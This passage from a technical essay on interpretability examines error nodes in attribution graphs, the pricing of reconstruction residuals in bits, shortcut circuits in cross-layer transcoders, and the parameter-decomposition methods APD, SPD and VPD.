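The scores also depend on which nodes count as errors, so the same completeness score can mean different things in different papers. A full attribution graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it and count the removed features as errors. On one prompt, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 nodes lowered completeness to 0.58. A pruned graph's score therefore reflects both what the dictionary missed and what the researchers removed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives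 a stricter definition, from the website Neuronpedia, that counts only features someone has put into a labelled group.

### Seeing where an explanation fails

Error nodes show where an explanation is incomplete, which is an important advantage over leaving the residual out. *Circuit Tracing* includes a prompt that asks for malicious software in scrambled spelling, which the model refuses to write. On the scrambled tokens, almost all the nodes in the graph are error nodes, so nobody can trace why the refusal features become active. A reader can see this gap at once, whereas a full replacement model might give a different answer without any sign of which layer or token caused it.

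The location of the errors can also suggest what to study next. In the Gemma 2 experiments, removing the errors in layers 11 to 18 did the most damage, which narrowed the search for the missing steps. Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs were better, and suggested using that share to measure SAE quality.

An incomplete graph can also be useful. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier to detect mistakes in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B. It used properties of each step's attribution graph, such as the number of active features and the density of connections. On arithmetic problems, it ranked an incorrect step above a correct one 92 percent of the time, against 76 percent for the best method that didn't use graphs. On school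 maths problems, the classifier trained on arithmetic did so only 57 percent of the time, so it had mostly learned patterns specific to one kind of task.

### Four prices for the same error nodes

None of these uses measures the error nodes on the same scale as the features. Consider a hypothetical graph for a model with 20 layers, a prompt of 10 tokens and activations with 2,000 entries. The graph has one error node for each token at each layer, so its 200 error nodes contain 400,000 numbers. Suppose 500 features are active. Each takes 27 bits, 19 to identify it among about 524,000 features and 8 for its activation, so the features take 13,500 bits in total.

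The table shows four ways to price the error nodes. The figures in the last three rows come from assumptions explained below.

| Price | Amount in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full content | 400,000 bits | How much information would restore every MLP output? |
| Share of attribution | 39 percent | How much of the traced influence starts at error nodes? |
| KL when removed | 1.15 bits per predicted token | How much worse are the predictions without them? |
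| Fewest bits within a tolerance | 133 bits | How small a correction would keep the predictions close? |

#### Full content

The figure of 400,000 bits assumes one bit per number, which is the rate for a Gaussian when the tolerance is a quarter of the residual's variance. Fel and colleagues calculated the code length of an SAE's residual in a similar way, and a researcher could do the same for each error node. At one bit per number, the error nodes make up 97 percent of the message, all of which a bit count covering only the features would leave out.

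The features can still save more than the 13,500 bits they take up. If they leave 11.5 percent of the variance unexplained, as the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model did, they save about 1.56 bits per number under the equal-variance assumption. The saving for the whole graph is then 624,000 bits, before subtracting the bits for the dictionary.

#### Share of attribution

The replacement and completeness scores are commonly used to measure how much of a circuit graph's influence comes from error nodes. A replacement score of 0.61 means that 39 percent of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. But a percentage can't be added to a code length of 13,500 bits. *Circuit Tracing* also uses the absolute size of each edge, so two error nodes with opposite effects both count in full, even if their effects on the output cancel.

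#### KL when removed

Suppose the original network gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9. Without any error nodes, the probability drops to 0.3, and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. The KL divergence is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.7) ≈ 1.15 bits.

The error nodes, which take 400,000 bits to send in full, therefore add about one bit to the code for the next token. Even if the predictions at all ten positions were equally bad, the total would be only about 11.5 bits, because the KL covers the choice of tokens, not the activations behind them.

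Researchers have made similar measurements. *Circuit Tracing* reports the KL caused by removing individual features on 20 prompts, and Marks and colleagues removed error nodes but measured faithfulness instead of KL. The same KL test would work for error nodes, although removing them one at a time can be misleading. If either of two nodes is enough to preserve the answer, removing just one causes no KL, so the individual KL values add up to zero even though removing both nodes might cause 1.15 bits.

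#### Fewest bits within a tolerance

A researcher could instead look for the shortest correction that keeps the KL below a chosen limit. Suppose that changing one number in each of five error nodes is enough. Each change takes 7.6 bits to identify the node, 11 to identify the number within it, and 8 to specify the value. The five changes take about 133 bits, or 1 percent of the bits used to describe the features.

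A researcher could measure the error by the length of the shortest correction that fixes the prediction, but this would be hard to calculate because there are far too many combinations of 400,000 numbers to check. The measure also needs a restriction, because the shortest correction might simply raise the score of the right token at the last layer, which would fix the prediction but explain nothing. The researcher could require each correction to copy part of the original error.

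The Gemma 2 experiment gives a rough idea of how small a correction can be. At 27 bits each, the 25 restored features would take 675 bits, while the removed errors contained about 55,000 numbers. But the restored features recovered only about 80 percent of the model's preference between two verb forms, and the researchers didn't measure its other predictions.

### Frozen attention

The 13,500 bits for the features also don't include the attention patterns. If the hypothetical model has 16 attention heads in each layer, it has 320 in total. For 10 tokens, each head's pattern contains 45 independent numbers, because each token has attention weights only for itself and the tokens before it, and those weights sum to 1. At 8 bits per number, the 14,400 numbers for all the heads take about 115,000 bits, more than eight times as many as the features. For a prompt ten times as long, the attention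 patterns take about 110 times as many bits, while the number of active features grows only about tenfold.

A receiver who can run the original network doesn't need to be sent the attention patterns or the error nodes, so a consistent account should count the bits for both or for neither.

Fixed attention patterns can hide the most important step even when there are few errors. In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, the model is given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and predicts "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came just before it. In another example, the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to features that mark the correct option, but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was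 correct.

*Circuit Tracing* calls its graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind. The replacement and completeness scores don't reveal the problem, because a connection that passes through a frozen attention pattern counts as explained. A graph could have a perfect replacement score and still omit the reason for the model's answer.

Inactive features leave a similar gap in the graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To explain why the model gives a made-up answer, a researcher needs to know what kept those features inactive, but the graph includes only active features by default.

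### Correct outputs from the wrong steps

A transcoder can also predict every MLP output correctly by a different calculation from the network's, which leaves no errors to count. Anthropic discusses this problem in a note in its Transformer Circuits Thread, using a network that computes absolute values. Two neurons are enough for each number, one for positive inputs and one for negative. A transcoder could instead have a separate feature that gives the right output for one common input, a step the network doesn't have.

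*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that cross-layer transcoders are especially likely to skip steps. An online post with the same title describes the experiments. The researchers built by hand a two-layer network that takes four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d, and checks whether both a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them.

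They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but they kept the second step. The researchers confirmed that the network used this step by cutting the connection between its layers, which left it unable to solve the task.

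The training objective favours the shortcut because it penalizes each active feature but adds little to the penalty when that feature writes to more layers. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers, its combined output vector is only twice as large as if it wrote to one.

The same shortcut would often shorten a two-part code. In the hypothetical graph, letting a feature write to one more layer adds 2,000 numbers to the dictionary, or 16,000 bits at 8 bits each. If this makes a later feature unnecessary, it saves 27 bits per use, so the description with the shortcut is shorter after about 600 uses. Counting bits therefore doesn't prevent this kind of mistake unless the shortcut needs many additional features. The researchers note that lookup tables may be impractical for tasks with more inputs.

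Evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in each layer. In Gemma 2, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder, but were spread fairly evenly across layers with per-layer transcoders.

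The two methods also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 completes the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the per-layer graph, features for lists of present-tense verbs helped produce "sell". These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead. The researchers found no matching features in the cross-layer graph, which suggested that the model had memorized the text.

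The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer graph could be right and that the intermediate structure might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. One reader of the post considered the licence example weak evidence, since the transcoder might have missed a feature in that case. One of the researchers replied that the training objective makes such omissions systematic, and that the team was working on more examples. Another reader asked for a test on inputs outside the 16 used in training, because skipped steps matter most if they lead to wrong predictions about new inputs. The researcher agreed that this would be worth trying, but pointed out that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every input and still be different calculations.

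*Circuit Tracing* had already acknowledged part of the problem. In one graph, per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, while the cross-layer transcoder showed a single step at the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read and less likely to break where a feature is missing, but it hides how the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. A higher replacement score can therefore come partly from skipping steps that the network uses.

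In the same report, Anthropic's tests don't show a clear overall advantage for per-layer transcoders. When the researchers altered earlier features, both kinds of transcoder predicted the direction of later changes about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had less squared error one layer later, but in the largest versions their errors grew slightly faster after that.

The researchers who built the two-layer network suggest penalizing a feature's output to each layer separately, so that writing to four layers would be penalized about four times as much as writing to one. They hadn't tested this when they published the post. A reader who had tried a similar penalty on Qwen3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

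## Decomposing weights instead of activations

SAEs and transcoders approximate what a network computes, and a transcoder can get every output right through steps that the network doesn't take. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, and aims for only a few pieces to matter on any one input.

Even when the pieces of a decomposition add up exactly to the weights, running only some of them can leave an error in the output. Suppose a layer doubles its first input and triples its second. Its weights split exactly into two pieces, one for each input. On the input (1, 0), the first piece alone gives (2, 0), the same as the whole layer. On (1, 0.1), the whole layer gives (2, 0.3), but the first piece still gives (2, 0), leaving an output residual of (0, 0.3).

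### Three demands on the pieces

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and writes it as a sum of other lists of the same length, called parameter components. The knowledge that the sky is blue, for example, might be spread over many neurons in several layers and still form a single component. Removing that component shouldn't change the output on inputs that don't involve the fact.

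They derive three demands from the minimum description length principle:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible on each input.
- Simplicity: each component uses as little computational machinery as possible.

The method aims to minimize the description length of the components used on each data point, across the training data. Minimality alone wouldn't reduce this length, because the whole network could count as one component that is always active, and simplicity alone would allow thousands of tiny components, most of them needed on every input. Faithfulness rules out decomposing a different set of weights that happens to give the same outputs.

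APD turns the demands into three training losses:

1. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
2. For the minimality loss, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It adds up the k components with the largest effects, runs the network with only those weights, and measures how far the output moves from the original.
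3. The simplicity loss is the sum of |λ|ᵖ over the singular values λ of each active component's matrices, with p between 0 and 1.

Despite its name, the minimality loss measures an output error. The researcher sets k, the average number of active components per input in a batch, in advance.

The simplicity loss stands in for matrix rank, the number of nonzero singular values. A rank-one matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. For a 768 by 768 matrix, that takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824, and each additional rank adds at most 1,536 more. At a fixed precision, a low-rank component has a short description. Rank changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly, but the sum of powers changes smoothly. With p = 0.5, singular values of 4 and 0 give a loss of 2, while 2 and 2 give 2.83, so the loss favors the lower-rank matrix.

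Unlike rank, this loss also falls when a component shrinks without reaching zero. Multiplying every singular value by 0.81 reduces the loss by 10 percent but leaves the rank unchanged.

### Toy models with known mechanisms

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. The first compresses several features into fewer dimensions and then recovers them. The second computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and the third spreads the same task over two layers. APD found the expected mechanisms with a small error.

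Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) later described several weaknesses of APD in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Each APD component takes as much memory as the whole network. The method works only for a narrow range of settings, and nobody knows the right k for a real network. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component. In the first toy model, APD's components were only about 0.9 times the correct length, possibly because of the simplicity loss.

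Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. For each one, a very small network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays in full. If g is 0, SPD may keep it, remove it or do anything in between, and the output should stay the same. One loss penalizes changes in the output under these random ablations, and another penalizes high importances, so that only subcomponents the network needs should keep an importance near 1.

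On networks that represent 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 in 10, SPD's subcomponents matched the correct directions to three decimal places and the correct lengths to within about 1 percent. The researchers then inserted an identity matrix, which copies its input, into the middle of the smaller network. SPD correctly found seven subcomponents, five for the features and two for the identity matrix, while APD failed on this network.

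APD and SPD decomposed the network with 50 neurons differently. Both split its input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function. APD also split the output matrix into 100, while SPD found 50 subcomponents there that were active together and so formed a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a bad choice of k, but they were originally unsure what the right answer for this matrix was. This case is therefore weaker evidence for SPD than the ones where they knew the answer beforehand.

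### A language model with 67 million parameters

In 2026, researchers at Goodfire and elsewhere extended the method to a small four-layer language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the new version adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. The decomposition covers 24 weight matrices with about 28 million weights and leaves out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

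The main change in VPD is how it ablates subcomponents. Besides trying random values of r, it uses gradient ascent to search for the values that damage the output most. This is meant to rule out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Suppose someone invents a separate component for every training example, each of which gives the right output on that example alone, and adds one more component to make the total match the original weights. Every input then needs one component and has no error. This decomposition fails if any combination of unneeded components may be switched back on, because components made for other inputs then disturb the output.

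The requirement also exposes components that cancel each other out. If one component adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5. VPD should therefore count both as important. In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers also say that adversarial ablation seemed important for finding which subcomponents their circuit graphs needed.

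The researchers provided 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were ever meaningfully active. Each token used 205 on average. The next table shows the model's loss with different versions of the weights.

| Weights used | Loss (nats) | Rise (bits per token) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 0 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82% |
| Random ablation of unneeded subcomponents | 2.84 | 0.19 | 27% |
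| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 0.33 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.45 | 8% |

The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same loss. Running only the selected subcomponents gives about the loss that the original model had an eighth of the way through training.

Adversarial ablation did far more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. The paper argues that complete robustness would be too strict, because a search can line up tiny disturbances from many unused parts that normally cancel, but how much robustness is enough remains undecided. Gross and colleagues faced a similar gap between worst-case and typical errors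 in their proofs.

### Comparisons with transcoders

The researchers replaced all four MLP sublayers with transcoders or with VPD's selected subcomponents and compared the rise in loss. At equal sparsity, the loss rose less with VPD than with transcoders trained in the usual way to minimize squared error at each layer. This held whether they measured sparsity by active parts per module, active parts per MLP output or active parameters.

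VPD trains on the model's final outputs, however, which could account for some of its advantage. When the researchers trained transcoders on output KL too, the best of them beat VPD, with per-layer transcoders with 16 active features raising the loss by about 0.23 nats, against 0.42 for VPD. But these transcoders always received the original network's activations as input. When transcoders trained this way instead received activations that earlier transcoders had altered, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 nats. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats in all the settings tested.

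This stability is better evidence for VPD than its scores in any one setting, because it suggests that the subcomponents don't depend on a particular pattern of errors elsewhere. When VPD was given eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed at 6,500 to 7,000, by a stricter count than the one above, while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size.

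VPD was less consistent than ordinary per-layer transcoders across runs from different random starting points. The vectors that make up its subcomponents had an average best-match similarity of about 0.5 between runs, against 0.81 for the transcoders. The paper suggests that a network may have many equally valid decompositions, which would make agreement between runs a less useful test.

Some subcomponents clearly affect behaviour in the expected way. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes one that recognizes the eyes of text emoticons such as ";)". The researchers edited it by hand to favour the letter "o", and the model then predicted shocked faces.

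### Where the residual is

Each method has a possible residual in the weights and another in the outputs:

| Method | Weights left over | Output error | How it selects parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| APD | Squared-error penalty | Divergence with the top k components | Gradients, with k fixed |
| SPD | Squared-error penalty | Divergence under random ablation | A small network for each subcomponent |
| VPD | A separate component with a squared-size penalty | KL under random and adversarial ablation | One large network |

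In APD and SPD, the components only approximately match the original weights, and whatever they miss is left out. VPD puts the difference into an extra component for each matrix, called Δ, so the components add up to the original weights by definition. This exact match is no more informative than the one that error nodes give a circuit graph. VPD treats Δ as unneeded on every input and ablates it along with the other unneeded parts, so Δ can't hold anything important without raising the output error.

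The table of losses shows that using all the subcomponents without Δ raises the loss by only 0.01 nats, so little is missing from the weights. Using only the selected subcomponents raises it by 0.23 nats, nearly all of which comes from leaving out the others.

A third residual can arise in the activations between layers. Braun and colleagues sometimes trained APD to match some of these activations too, because the selected components might otherwise reach the right output by a different calculation. VPD isn't normally trained to match them. The VPD paper reports a squared error of 0.41 in these activations under random ablation, compared with 0.33 for a version trained to reduce it.

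### Penalty coefficients as exchange rates

None of the three training objectives measures its residuals in bits under a stated code. Each is a weighted sum of different kinds of error and complexity. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the demands can conflict and that the researcher must decide how to weight them.

The coefficient on active subcomponents determines how much each extra one must reduce the output KL to lower the total. Suppose one decomposition uses 100 subcomponents per token with an output KL of 0.40 nats, and another uses 200 with a KL of 0.25. The extra 100 subcomponents remove 0.15 nats, or 0.0015 nats each, so the second decomposition has the lower total only if the penalty per active subcomponent is below 0.0015.

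For VPD, the published coefficients and final losses make it possible to work out the actual rate.

| Term | Coefficient | Final value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared size of Δ | 10,000,000 | 0.0000024 | 24.0 |
| KL under random ablation | 0.5 | 0.242 | 0.12 |
| KL under adversarial ablation | 0.5 | 0.573 | 0.29 |
| Importance penalties, combined | 0.0002 | 1,102 | 0.22 |

Dividing 0.22 nats by the 205 subcomponents active on an average token gives about 0.0011 nats, or 0.0015 bits, per active subcomponent. Identifying 205 subcomponents out of 10,000 in a message takes about 1,440 bits with Ramírez and Sapiro's combination code, or 7 bits each. VPD's objective therefore gives the same weight to one bit of output error as to roughly 4,500 bits spent identifying active subcomponents.

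An equal exchange between description length and output error would be useless here, as it was for SAEs, because activating almost nothing would give the shortest total. Researchers who care about how the network reaches its predictions have to give output errors more weight than they have in a message, and they can't determine how much more from the message's length.

SPD's toy experiments show what happens when the rate is wrong. When the penalty on importance was too low, several subcomponents became active for a single function. When it was too high, importances fell far below 1, output errors rose, and the output matrix split into about 100 pieces instead of 50. The best setting was recognizable because the toy models had an expected answer to compare it with, which a language model does not have.

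The penalty on Δ makes up 97 percent of the final total, although its influence on training depends on how fast it changes, not on its size. Halving every number in Δ would reduce the penalty from 24 to 6, and halving them again would reduce it to 1.5. In contrast, a bit count under a Gaussian code with a fixed tolerance would fall by one bit per weight, or about 28 million bits, with each halving until the errors fell below the tolerance.

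Sending Δ with a tolerance of 1 percent of its variance would take about 94 million bits, or 0.09 bits per token over a billion tokens. That is few bits per token for a large dataset, but the coefficient isn't based on this figure. The paper recommends raising the coefficient tenfold at a time until the full set of subcomponents has almost no output error, and notes that overshooting does little harm.

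### The uncharged importance network

VPD uses a separate transformer, with eight layers and vectors of 2,048 entries, to choose subcomponents. Its published dimensions imply about 539 million parameters, roughly 19 times as many as the weights it helps to explain. The objective does not penalize the transformer's size, and the comparisons with transcoders leave it out even when they count active parameters. By comparison, four per-layer transcoders with about 4,000 features each together contain about 25 million parameters, including the encoders that select their features.

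The importance network counts toward the description length only if the sender transmits it. A sender who lists the active subcomponents for every token doesn't need to, because the receiver can use the lists without knowing how they were computed. The lists take about 1,440 bits per token. Sending the network instead would take 4.3 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter, so the lists take more bits beyond about 3 million tokens.

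But the importance network takes the original network's activations at every layer as input, so only a receiver who has the original network could use it, and that receiver needs no message. The message must therefore still include the selections.

The selections could also convey part of the answer. Stating a selection takes 1,440 bits, far more than the 15.6 bits, at most, needed to specify a next token. The paper describes a version of this problem. Training VPD to minimize the error with only the selected subcomponents would produce almost perfect scores without capturing more of the network's computation. Random and adversarial ablation make this harder because they can turn the other subcomponents back on and disturb any output that depends on those subcomponents being off.

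### Does rank belong in the description?

Rank is a reasonable guide to how many numbers a component contains, but it can be a poor guide to its complexity. An identity matrix has full rank, although "copy the input" describes it completely. In the toy network with 40 features, SPD needs ten rank-one pieces to describe a ten-dimensional copy.

Rank can also understate a component's complexity. If two unrelated circuits read from the same direction, their sum can still have rank one, and combining them doesn't increase the number of active subcomponents. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* cites a theoretical network in which 64 circuits collapse into eight rank-one matrices in this way. It also reports signs of the same fault in some VPD decompositions, where one subcomponent seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether its input was strongly positive or strongly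 negative.

In response, they kept the rank-one limit and added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a subcomponent is active. If a subcomponent is active s times in a batch, the penalty is proportional to s × log₂(1 + s). In a batch of 32,768 tokens, this product is about 229,000 for one subcomponent that is active on half the tokens, and about 213,000 in total for two that are each active on a quarter. Splitting the first subcomponent into two specialized parts therefore lowers the penalty.

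They motivate the logarithm with an argument about precision. If rounding a subcomponent's numbers by δ adds an error proportional to δ² on each use, the total error over s uses is proportional to s × δ². A subcomponent used four times as often therefore needs a δ half as large to keep the total error constant, which takes one more bit per number. This is the same ½ log₂ growth that Ramírez and Sapiro used for dictionaries. But a sender who transmits the dictionary once would send those extra bits only once, while VPD's penalty counts them at every use. The researchers say they chose the formula largely by trial and error.

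Rank returns when they group subcomponents into larger components. The cost of a grouping into k components is

Σ sᵢ × (log₂ k + α × rᵢ),

where sᵢ is how often component i is active and rᵢ is its rank. The first term suits a receiver who has the whole dictionary and needs only to know which components are active. The second suits a reader who sees each example separately and has to receive the matrices every time. The coefficient α mixes the two. If two rank-one subcomponents are equally common and each is active 90 percent of the time that the other is, merging them lowers the cost when α is below about 60, for k = 10,000.

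α would be far larger if it measured the bits the second reader actually needs. At 8 bits per number, a rank-one piece of a 768-by-768 matrix takes about 12,300 bits, so merging would shorten the description only for subcomponents that are active together more than 99.9 percent of the time. For a reader who already has the dictionary, α would be zero, and merging would shorten the description for any pair of these subcomponents that is ever active together. The researchers didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because they found most subcomponents understandable on their own. They regard both rank and the frequency penalty as stand-ins for computational simplicity, for which they have no general measure.
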